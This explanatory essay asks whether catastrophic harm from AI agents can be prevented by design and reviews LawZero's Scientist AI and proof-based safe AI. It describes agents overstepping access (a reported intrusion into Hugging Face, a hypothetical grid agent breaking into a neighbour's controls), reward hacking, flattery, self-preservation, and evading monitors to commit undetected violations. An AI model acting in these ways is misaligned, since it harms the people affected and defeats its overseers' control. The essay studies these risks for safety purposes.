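# Whether catastrophic harms from autonomous AI systems can be prevented by design

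## What it would mean to prevent catastrophe by design

Preventing catastrophe by design means trying to make catastrophic harm unlikely through choices made before it can occur. Some of these choices are technical, such as how a company trains an AI system and what it connects the system to. Others are institutional, such as a law that requires outside testing before release. The alternative is to notice when something has gone wrong, shut the system down and repair the damage. A society can do both, but some harms spread too fast or last too long for repair to be much use.

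The question has become pressing because AI agents act on computers as well as answer questions. Santos Paulo (2026) recounts in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that in July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during what was supposed to be a controlled test of hacking skill. The attack was not a catastrophe, but nobody had ordered it.

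### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out its own steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot only writes text, so if someone asks it how to return a pair of shoes, it lists the steps and the person does the work. An agent with the right permissions finds the receipt in the person's email, fills in the return form and books the collection.

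A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and network access. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) describe the harness under its older name, "scaffolding", in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*. The software sends the model a prompt, turns the reply into a command that a browser or server can execute, returns the result to the model and repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. Because the harness also determines what the agent can access, a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with an administrator's password.

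Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Toner and colleagues list four traits that raise it: having complex, long-term goals, working in open-ended surroundings, planning without step-by-step instructions, and acting directly instead of advising a person. A chatbot that gives tips to a human hacker has little of any of these, while a system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion on a one-line order has a lot of all four. At Toner and colleagues' workshop in May 2024, twenty-six months before the attack on Hugging Face, they asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

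### How training can produce goals that nobody specified

Developers train an agent's network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections until its outputs score better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides training into pre-training and post-training.

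In pre-training, the network learns to imitate human writing, using a large part of everything ever digitised. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't prepare it for any particular task. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio divides this reinforcement learning into three kinds. The first trains reasoning. The model writes out a private chain of thought before answering a checkable problem, and training strengthens the chains that end in a correct answer. The second trains action. The model uses software tools and deals with people, and it is rewarded for completing tasks. The third trains for approval, rewarding responses that human raters like or that score highly with an AI system built to predict those raters' judgments.

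In his essay, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the founders of modern deep learning, tries to explain misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that reinforcement learning leaves a network acting as if it were pursuing the things that used to earn it reward, even after the rewards have stopped. His explanation does not require the system to be conscious or malicious.

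On this account, unintended goals have several origins. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, so a network that reproduces patterns in the text also reproduces something of those goals, including self-preservation, which appears throughout human writing. Training for approval adds to the problem because approval is a vague target. A system can win it by flattering raters or withholding information from them, and text that agrees with the reader often scores better than text that is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero, argues more generally that such training rewards an output for its effect on the person judging it, and so favours outputs that steer people over outputs that simply inform them.

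Instrumental goals are useful steps towards almost any other goal. An agent that stays in operation, learns about its surroundings and gains control over them will complete more tasks of nearly every kind. So training that rewards only completed tasks can favour all three behaviours, even though no developer asked for them.

A system may also come to treat the score itself as its target. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose, as when a program passes its tests because someone has rigged them. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that has an internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. It reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

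Why not penalise the bad behaviour? Developers do, and Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, works through the incentives that result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a task earns 10 points, that a detected violation of a safety rule costs 50, and that the monitor catches one violation in ten. If the agent can finish only by breaking the rule, then breaking it earns on average 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, and obeying earns nothing. In general the violation pays whenever

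*gain from the violation > chance of detection × penalty.*

A monitor that catches three violations in ten reverses the result, since the average falls to 10 − 15 = −5. But more training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance of detection and makes the agent less safe.

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that a reward can encode a rule only as a penalty for breaking it. A large enough gain outweighs the penalty even when detection is certain, and training applies the penalty only to violations that somebody notices.

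This account does not establish what caused any particular incident. Bengio offers his causes as hypotheses, and Baum and colleagues say that they are describing what training selects for and that a given model may turn out better. They also mention a case that fits the account poorly, in which an unreleased OpenAI model occasionally wrote notes telling its own continuation to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found that the model gained no reward from doing so and suspects a bug, so not every unintended action traces back to an incentive. The account still gives a reason to expect unintended goals from present methods, and to doubt that heavier penalties alone would remove them.

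### From a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm is damage on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital infrastructure, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. A stolen dataset falls far short of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a higher bar and study only permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Their bookkeeping is useful for either standard. If *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* the probability that humanity, having suffered one, still avoids every permanent outcome, then the risk of permanent loss along that route is *p*(1 − *Q*). Backup systems and recovery plans raise *Q*. Prevention by design is mostly an effort to lower *p*. (Their full sum has another term, for a permanent loss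 of control that creeps in without any disaster.)

For an agent to cause such harm, four things have to come together:

1. Capability: the agent can do something dangerous.
2. A harmful aim or an error: it pursues the wrong end, uses the wrong means or makes a serious mistake.
3. Access: it has some channel to the world, whether a network connection, a set of controls or a person who acts on its advice.
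4. Failed safeguards: nothing blocks or contains the action in time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates the model's capabilities and propensities from its surroundings, meaning its permissions and deployment context, and finds the evidence about the model scattered and unevenly evaluated. The surroundings are easier to vary in an experiment. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents worked through ordinary tasks while the experimenters varied the pressure to reach the goal, the strength of the constraints, and whether an unsafe action was available. Loss of control rose from 0% to 55% of runs when constraints were weakened and an unsafe action was available, and pressure only amplified the effect. The result fits the idea of a chain, in which a bad condition may do nothing until it combines with another, though an agent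 overstepping its authority in a test is far from a catastrophe.

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company puts an agent in charge of balancing supply and demand for a region of three million people. Its training rewarded low costs and few recorded outages. One hot evening, demand exceeds supply, and no permitted action will meet the target. The agent still has a connection, left over from maintenance work, to a neighbouring operator's control system. It uses the connection to break in and divert power. The neighbour's lines overload, and the failure spreads, leaving hospitals and water pumps across several countries without electricity for weeks.

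Balancing a grid requires forecasting and scheduling, not the ability to break into computers, so the company could have bought a narrower system without that ability. This would have been somewhat less convenient, since a general-purpose model could also have read the fault reports and written to the engineers.

The harmful aim arose because the developer rewarded the system only for meeting the target. If the developer had also rewarded an honest report that the target was out of reach, the system might have scored best that evening by alerting the control room, which could have ordered short, planned blackouts. Baum and colleagues call the strength of the reward for task success "goal pressure", and they expect lower pressure to make violations rarer but not impossible.

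Engineers could have removed the forgotten connection that gave the agent access, or limited the agent to a short list of commands for power stations in its own region. They could have gone further and let the agent only recommend actions, with a person approving each one. But a grid sometimes needs correcting within seconds, and a person may be too slow.

That leaves the safeguards. A guardrail, a check that can block a proposed action before it takes effect, could have rejected the command. Automatic switches on the neighbour's lines could have isolated the overload. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, and it works badly if they share a weakness. If the guardrail and the switches both rely on measurements that the agent can alter, one false reading defeats them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

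Breaking any one link would have stopped this disaster, but not every disaster the agent could take part in. A malicious employee might give it a harmful order that it carries out faithfully. Or the grid might run well for twenty years while the staff forget how to operate it by hand, so that they lose control without a break-in or even a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that we can conclude little about the total risk from closing one route until someone has looked at the others.

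These are all technical choices about training, architecture (how the parts of a system fit together) or permissions. None of them gives the electricity company, or the firm that sold it the agent, a reason to make them, and nearly all require the developer to give up some money, time or performance for a safer design. Institutional choices influence the people who face that trade-off. A regulator could forbid anyone to connect an agent to the grid until it passes set tests. The law could give outside assessors employee-like access to the company that trains the model. Governments could also agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

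In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, Bengio asked for much of this. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it, report every security incident, hold a licence and carry liability insurance. Incident reports are a response to the accident they describe, but they count as design for the next system. Existing arrangements are looser. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and most risk management remained voluntary.

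### Three conditions

Whether design can prevent catastrophe is really three questions, because prevention succeeds only if all of the following hold:

1. A safe enough design exists.
2. People can know, before they rely on it, that it works.
3. Everyone whose system could cause a catastrophe uses it.

Whether a design is safe enough depends partly on how many agents will use it. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of taking a catastrophic action, a million agents will take about one such action a day. A design that is safe enough for a single laboratory may therefore be far too dangerous for a widely used product.

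A developer might build a safe agent but be unable to tell it apart from a dangerous one that behaves well when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes passing a test weaker evidence of safety. Baum and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because what matters is how an agent behaves when nobody is watching, and no behavioural test can observe that. For the most serious prohibitions, they would therefore make the agent unable to take the forbidden action. This helps with the second condition, since an engineer can check whether a connection exists without knowing anything about the agent's inclinations. But it works only for dangers that somebody listed in advance, and in the grid example nobody had listed the old maintenance line.

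Prevention requires everyone to use the safe agent, because safety at one company does not protect people from another company's system. If nineteen electricity companies install the safe agent and the twentieth does not, the shared grid is still exposed. Models with downloadable weights make universal use harder to achieve, because a developer cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. "Everyone" only has to include those who can build or run a system capable of catastrophe. That group is fairly small at present, but it grows as such systems get cheaper.

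People who raise the objection from competition deny this last condition. They argue that safe designs have drawbacks, and that a developer that accepts them falls behind rivals that do not. Customers, investors and governments reward the rivals, so the safe design goes unused or survives only in a weakened form. People who hold this view can grant every other condition, even that the design exists and has a mathematical proof of its safety, because it could still make no difference. Better safety research therefore answers the objection only where it reduces the drawbacks. Otherwise, the answer has to be a constraint that binds the rivals too.

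AI companies make a version of the argument when they say they are locked in a race. Bengio told the Security Council that the race results from choices, including the companies' own, and that they could slow down if they wished. That is fair, but each company may be choosing sensibly given what it expects the others to do, in which case knowing that it has a choice changes little. Bengio seems to recognize this, since he advised the Council not to count on the companies slowing down and asked governments for licensing and international agreements instead.

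## The argument for AI that predicts but has no goals

If training an AI system on results tends to give it goals that nobody specified, one way to avoid this is to build a powerful system without goals. Bengio has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, including the statement that a certain action will cause harm, and it would have no preference about what happened next. In June 2025, he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

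*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made the original case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and fifteen co-authors released in July 2026, adds precise definitions and a theorem. The newer paper bears mainly on the first condition for prevention, that a safe enough design exists.

### Intelligence without goals

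Bengio and colleagues break agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be highly intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A program that learns from photographs to estimate the chance that a mole is cancerous doesn't have it. That program would acquire a preference of sorts, though, if its developer made missed cancers count double.

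The argument for Scientist AI is that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness and limits the affordances to answering questions with probabilities. Earlier writers on "oracle" AI had imagined confining a finished superintelligence and asking it questions, which is risky if its goals lead it to try to escape. LawZero hopes to train the system so that it never develops goals.

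An ordinary language model also starts out as a predictor, but because it predicts human writing, it picks up some of the writers' goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares an AI that predicts without having goals to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The design is meant to achieve this in three stages, which cover the training data, the training itself and the release of answers.

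### Recording who said what

In ordinary pre-training, the network receives "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth orbits the Sun" in the same form. LawZero would turn nearly every sentence into a record of who said it, where and when, a conversion it calls epistemic contextualisation. "The Earth is flat" would become a statement that a flat-Earth society made in 2025, which is a true record of a false claim. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

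*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody flooding the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages will tend to repeat the claim, and every additional page makes the problem harder to fix. A model trained on records of who said what learns more about the people who post such pages and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

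A system that modeled only who had said what would be of little use, however, because a guardrail has to estimate whether an action *will* cause harm, not just what people would say about it. So for every recorded claim, the system must also be trained to consider that someone may have made the claim because it is true. Suppose a thousand doctors in different countries write that a drug damages the liver. A single unobserved fact, that the drug does damage the liver, explains all thousand records more simply than a separate account of what each doctor tends to say. For this reason, LawZero's researchers expect the system to favor explanations based on facts over those based on habits of speech, but they present this as an assumption to test. The assumption seems safest in medicine and physics, where measurements can correct what people say. The researchers acknowledge that the system is not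 guaranteed to reach the truth on moral questions.

### Training the Predictor

The second stage trains a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability you get for a statement when you start from an initial probability, called the prior, and adjust it for the evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose a new chemical has a 10% chance of being toxic, which is odds of 1 to 9. A laboratory then reports that it is toxic, and such a report is four times as likely if the chemical is toxic as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a second laboratory independently finds the same thing, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second laboratory merely copied the first, the probability stays at 31%, which is one reason to keep the source attached to every claim.

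The real calculation would use the whole dataset as evidence and causal theories of the world as hypotheses, with a prior that favours theories with shorter descriptions. To answer a question, it would average the forecasts of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose one theory has a probability of 60% and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 40% and gives it a 50% chance. The average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues consider this averaging a major safety advantage, because ordinary training often allows a network to assign all the probability to one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

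Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the Predictor only approximates it. For hard questions, a second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns a probability to each, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. The Explainer's suggestions can be inventive or misleading to any degree, provided that the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

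LawZero calls the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and never on the effects the answers would have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

### Removing the incentive to steer

Consequence-invariant training is training in which nothing rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the effects its answers have, or would have, on the world.

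An AI system that publishes forecasts about a shaky bank illustrates what this excludes. The system announces a 90% chance of collapse, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses, so the forecast appears accurate. If the developer keeps whichever version of the network has the best record after release, this selection will favour versions whose forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. Selection can produce this tendency without anyone intending it, just as training chatbots on users' approval can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

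In LawZero's design, the developer fixes the dataset before training starts and scores the network only on how closely it approximates the posterior for that dataset. If the network forecasts that a bank will collapse and it does, the developer can add the collapse to the dataset for a later training run, but it can't improve the score of the network that made the forecast. The developer also can't use the consequences of the network's predictions to choose between saved versions of it. That would be awkward for a commercial developer, since companies normally keep the versions that customers like, which is selection by consequences even if the training code follows the rule.

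The Predictor still has to foresee the effects of its own answers, or its forecasts about banks would be badly wrong. So training includes hypothetical questions: how likely is a collapse if the system publishes a forecast of 90%, and how likely if it publishes 10%? Sometimes either forecast would prove accurate if published. The harness then chooses between them using a rule that people can read, and they could, for instance, require it to choose the less harmful forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to such hypothetical questions.

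*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also uses symmetry to define consequence-invariant training formally. Training is consequence-invariant if it proceeds the same way when futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart are swapped everywhere. A fair coin landing heads and the same coin landing tails are two such futures. A procedure that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would behave differently after the swap, so it is not consequence-invariant.

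One of the paper's examples shows that the protection has gaps. In it, a point wanders left and right along a line, and the Predictor's published forecasts can nudge it. A Predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the point from both sides towards a spot left of centre, because swapping left and right would move that spot. It could steer the point towards the centre, which the swap leaves in place. The researchers also say they have not yet worked out exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain-language rule.

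### The guardrail

In the third stage, the harness determines whether to release an answer or carry out an action. It gets two probabilities from the Predictor, the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead and the probability if it abstains, and compares their log-odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

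Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system abstains and 1% if it acts. The rise in log-odds is

*ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −4.6 + 6.9 = 2.3.*

If the designer set the threshold at 1, the guardrail blocks the action. An action that raised the chance of harm only to 0.2% would add about 0.7, so the guardrail would allow it.

A threshold of 1 blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. This makes the rule strict about rare disasters and rather lenient when harm is already likely. If the chance of harm is 50% without the action and 60% with it, the log-odds rise by only 0.4. The rule allows this action even though it adds ten percentage points of risk, while the blocked action added less than one. A designer could address this by adding a separate limit on the probability of harm.

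The rule also treats abstaining as the safe choice. Abstaining is usually safe for a chatbot, but an electricity grid controller that does nothing for ten seconds may cause a blackout. LawZero's researchers say that such settings need a separate analysis and a cautious default action.

Small risks can accumulate too. If ten actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5, and these increases add up, the guardrail allows every action while the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%. The design therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment. The researchers don't prove that a perfect Predictor behind this guardrail would stay within that limit, and they say that someone has to check or assume this for each use.

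A company could use the same guardrail on an ordinary agent it doesn't trust, alongside the independent checks and operational controls that *AI Safety* (2026) recommends.

### The safety theorem

Training aims at the honest posterior but never fully reaches it. The theorem concerns the networks produced along the way, any of which might be inaccurate in a dangerous direction. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail, rather than using a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm over the whole deployment by more than the designer's limit. These log-odds are calculated from the ideal posterior.

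Now sort all possible Predictors into groups by their loss, which is the training process's measure of how far they are from the posterior. Within each group, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous. Call the largest of these fractions the starting share, and call the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any group the enrichment. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

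*chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ starting share × enrichment.*

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless. The proof takes only a few lines, but the bound's usefulness depends on whether the share and the multiplier are small. The researchers argue that they are but do not prove it, and they concede that nobody can compute either quantity directly.

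They argue that the starting share is tiny because these harms require many mistakes, all in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 risky turns each, the guardrail must let through 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of comparable Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10 to the power of 20,000.

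The researchers describe the number as illustrative, and it shouldn't reassure anyone much, because mistakes inside a network tend to have shared causes. If one comparable Predictor in a hundred has picked up the idea that slow emotional manipulation is harmless, that misconception could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share is back to one in a hundred. This is a common-cause failure inside a single safeguard. The researchers count such a systematic misconception as dangerous but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other data. They accept that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie where a network can vary a lot with little change in its loss.

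Another difficulty is which Predictors to count. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among networks that predict nearly as well as the ideal, and random initialisation almost never produces such a network. A random network can't carry out a plot, but it can't do anything else either, so its harmlessness is little evidence that dangerous Predictors are rare among accurate ones.

The case for low enrichment seems better. Ordinary reinforcement learning can push a network towards undetected violations because they earn more reward. Consequence-invariant training removes that push, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if some feature that helps a network fit the data also tends to make it dangerous. Removing a known cause of misalignment is quite valuable even without a theorem. But such accidents are hard to rule out in the abstract, because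 no one knows much about which networks training tends to find.

A weaker result does not depend on the claim about enrichment. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would converge on the posterior, and the system would be safe as long as the posterior stayed within the limit for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues had similarly argued in 2025 that more computing power should make a Scientist AI more accurate and therefore safer, whereas it seems to make present agents more prone to deception. But no developer has unlimited computing power, and the theorem is meant to cover the networks that developers can actually train.

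The researchers also propose a test of their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. A laboratory could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim. But the search could find none even if the claim were false, so the test can't satisfy the second condition for prevention, that people know the design works before they rely on it.

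### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee. It addresses one risk, that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Quite a lot falls outside it:

- Honest mistakes. A Predictor with too little data or computing power can misjudge an action badly without any hidden aim, and one misjudgment may be enough for a disaster.
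- Dangers missing from the evidence. The theorem measures safety by the posterior, not by the truth. If no record mentions the forgotten maintenance line in the grid example, a perfect Predictor may rate the agent's plan as safe.
- Misuse by people, and attacks through hostile questions or poisoned data.
- A finished algorithm for recording sources. The paper lists what the conversion must achieve, and somebody still has to build software that does it reliably for an enormous body of text.
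- A definition of harm. Designers must specify the harmful event, and the researchers remark that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher one will do here, because nothing trains the Predictor to pursue or avoid it.
- Groups of Predictors that interact, and agents that use a Predictor as a component.

For preventing catastrophe, the theorem's most serious gap is probably that it doesn't cover accidental errors. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a gradual escape from oversight, but a guardrail could cause a catastrophe by approving a single wrong command to a dam or a power station.

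### Could goals arise anyway?

Accurate prediction itself seems to be a goal, so it could lead to instrumental goals. A system that pursued accuracy might take over more computers, or make the world less varied so that it is easier to predict.

LawZero's researchers reply that the Predictor doesn't pursue accuracy in that sense. Training adjusts it to fit a fixed set of records, and nothing it could do to the world would improve the fit. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan hard to sustain.

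This is a good answer to the worry about goals that come from rewards, but it is weaker against a goal that appears inside the network as a by-product. To predict fraudsters and scheming AI agents, the Predictor needs some internal model of how they plan, and that model could in principle start to influence its answers. The researchers argue that such an influence would either show up in the Explainer's written reasoning or cause consistent errors on safety questions, which training penalises. They admit that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in words. Getting a network to reveal everything it has learned, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is an open problem that they claim to have solved only in part. Their reply depends on the starting share and the enrichment being small, and nobody has measured either.

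### A Predictor inside an agent

The Predictor has no goal, but it is easy to make it part of an agent that has one. Bengio and colleagues explain that a program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what someone with a given goal would do next, carry out the answer, and feed the outcome back to it.

The researchers accept this, and limit their guarantee to the Predictor. They reply that such an agent's goal would at least be written in code that people can read, and that a guardrail could check every step. Fornasiere and colleagues would go further and stop members of the public from asking how any agent would behave, including innocent questions about what a good doctor would do. None of these measures restrains someone who has a copy of the Predictor and removes the harness. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and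 that a technical solution is not enough.

Using the Predictor to guard another company's agent raises a different problem. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, an agent that submits a thousand different dangerous plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The agent can also search for these mistakes while it works, which nothing in the Predictor's own training did. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, which would require the Predictor to keep pace with the best agents in the world.

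### Could it compete with ordinary agents?

AI that predicts but has no goals may not be able to keep pace with AI that acts. Useful AI systems run experiments, search for information, try things and adapt, and a system that only answers questions seems like a poor substitute.

LawZero's researchers reply that the harness can do all of that, including searching databases and running code on the Predictor's behalf, so long as the results improve its answer to the current question and don't train it to influence the world. They also argue that attributed records contain everything in the original text and more, so a good Predictor could in principle do whatever an ordinary language model does when it predicts the next word, though they haven't tested this.

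LawZero claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is right within the theory, because the training that makes the Predictor accurate also makes a dangerous one unlikely. But answering questions accurately is different from doing a job well. Companies train agents to do jobs well largely by rewarding completed tasks, and consequence-invariant training rules this out for the Predictor wherever the reward depends on effects in the world. A system built around the Predictor would have to choose its actions by predicting the results of many candidates, which could be slow and expensive. The full design also can't start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to convert its data and train a new network from scratch. A guardrail is easier to sell, because the customer keeps its agent and pays only for the checking, but the guardrail still has to be capable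 enough to do that checking. How much these drawbacks would disadvantage a developer depends on what its rivals do.

### What LawZero has built so far

No results from a Scientist AI trained at scale appear to be public. The July 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. LawZero's research page lists the 2025 paper, the non-technical overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and a study of existing language models. In that study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that the models could easily identify which sentence had been affected. This finding may be relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the study didn't test Scientist AI.

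The closest thing to a working part of such an AI is a type of older, much smaller neural network. Bengio and colleagues point to these networks, which generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. They have handled only narrow subjects with short theories, and as of 2025 no one had shown that the method would scale.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by further training an existing language model on attributed records with the new objective and seeing whether it becomes more honest or reasons better. They could also check whether it gives different answers to "is this true?" and "would people say this?" in fields where it has seen only what people say. If it didn't, the first stage of the design would have failed. THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the organisation planned to begin with open-source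 models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine essay from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

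## Proofs of safe behaviour and agents that accept being shut down

LawZero's theorem depends on two quantities that nobody can measure. Some researchers want a guarantee that an engineer can check line by line. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, argues that testing alone can't provide one. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

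### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows, or at least that the chance of a violation stays below a given limit.

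Suppose a chemical plant puts an AI system in charge of a tank that may burst above 10 bar. The engineers' world model has three assumptions:

- With the relief valve closed, the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar between one gauge reading and the next.
- With the valve open, the pressure doesn't rise.
- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar.

The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The AI system can run the tank in any way, except that a simple override opens the valve whenever the gauge shows 9 bar or more.

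The proof shows that a tank that starts at or below 9.5 bar stays there. If the true pressure is below 9.2 bar, it can rise by at most 0.3, which leaves it below 9.5. If it is between 9.2 and 9.5 bar, the gauge shows at least 9, the valve opens and the pressure doesn't rise. Either way, the pressure is at or below 9.5 bar at the next reading, and the same argument applies.

The proof holds whatever the AI system does below 9 bar. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even a malicious one, provided that it can't tamper with the override. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the same idea to actions in general. An AI system would have to supply a proof of safety with every action it proposed, and secure hardware would block any action that lacked one. The system wouldn't need to be honest, because even a very intelligent system can't produce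 a valid proof of a false theorem. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check one.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof is about the model of the tank. If the real valve rusts shut, or a contaminant makes the contents react faster, the tank can burst even though the proof contains no error. Real systems that were formally verified have failed in this way, when attackers broke into them by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, though this seems a less pressing concern than physical faults such as a rusted valve.

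Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

With one gauge reading a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, this guarantees safety with a probability of about 92% over a day and almost zero over a year. The tank may well last the year, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof gives little reason to expect it. The researchers therefore also want a monitor that compares the readings with the model's predictions and switches control to a backup system when they diverge. This would help with a rusty valve if the monitor detected the problem soon enough.

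An agent that deals with people, markets and other software needs a far larger model. The researchers argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need accurate knowledge of the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. But that knowledge might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. A guarantee also requires broader knowledge than a harmful plan does, because it has to cover every route to disaster rather than just one. The researchers also suggest making the proof hold whatever people do, much as the tank's proof holds for any rise up to 0.3 bar. This avoids having to predict people, but few useful actions are safe under every possible human response.

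The specification is easy to write for a tank but hard to write for "no catastrophe". Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can substitute something measurable, such as the electricity company's target of few *recorded* outages, but a system that optimises for the substitute may find ways to meet it without achieving the real aim.

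Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with narrower requirements. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones could each require a proof before operating, and no one would have to define catastrophe. This is more promising than a single broad specification, because any one of the checks could stop the attack. But someone must still specify which DNA sequences are dangerous, and a new virus may not resemble the known ones.

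### Rice's theorem

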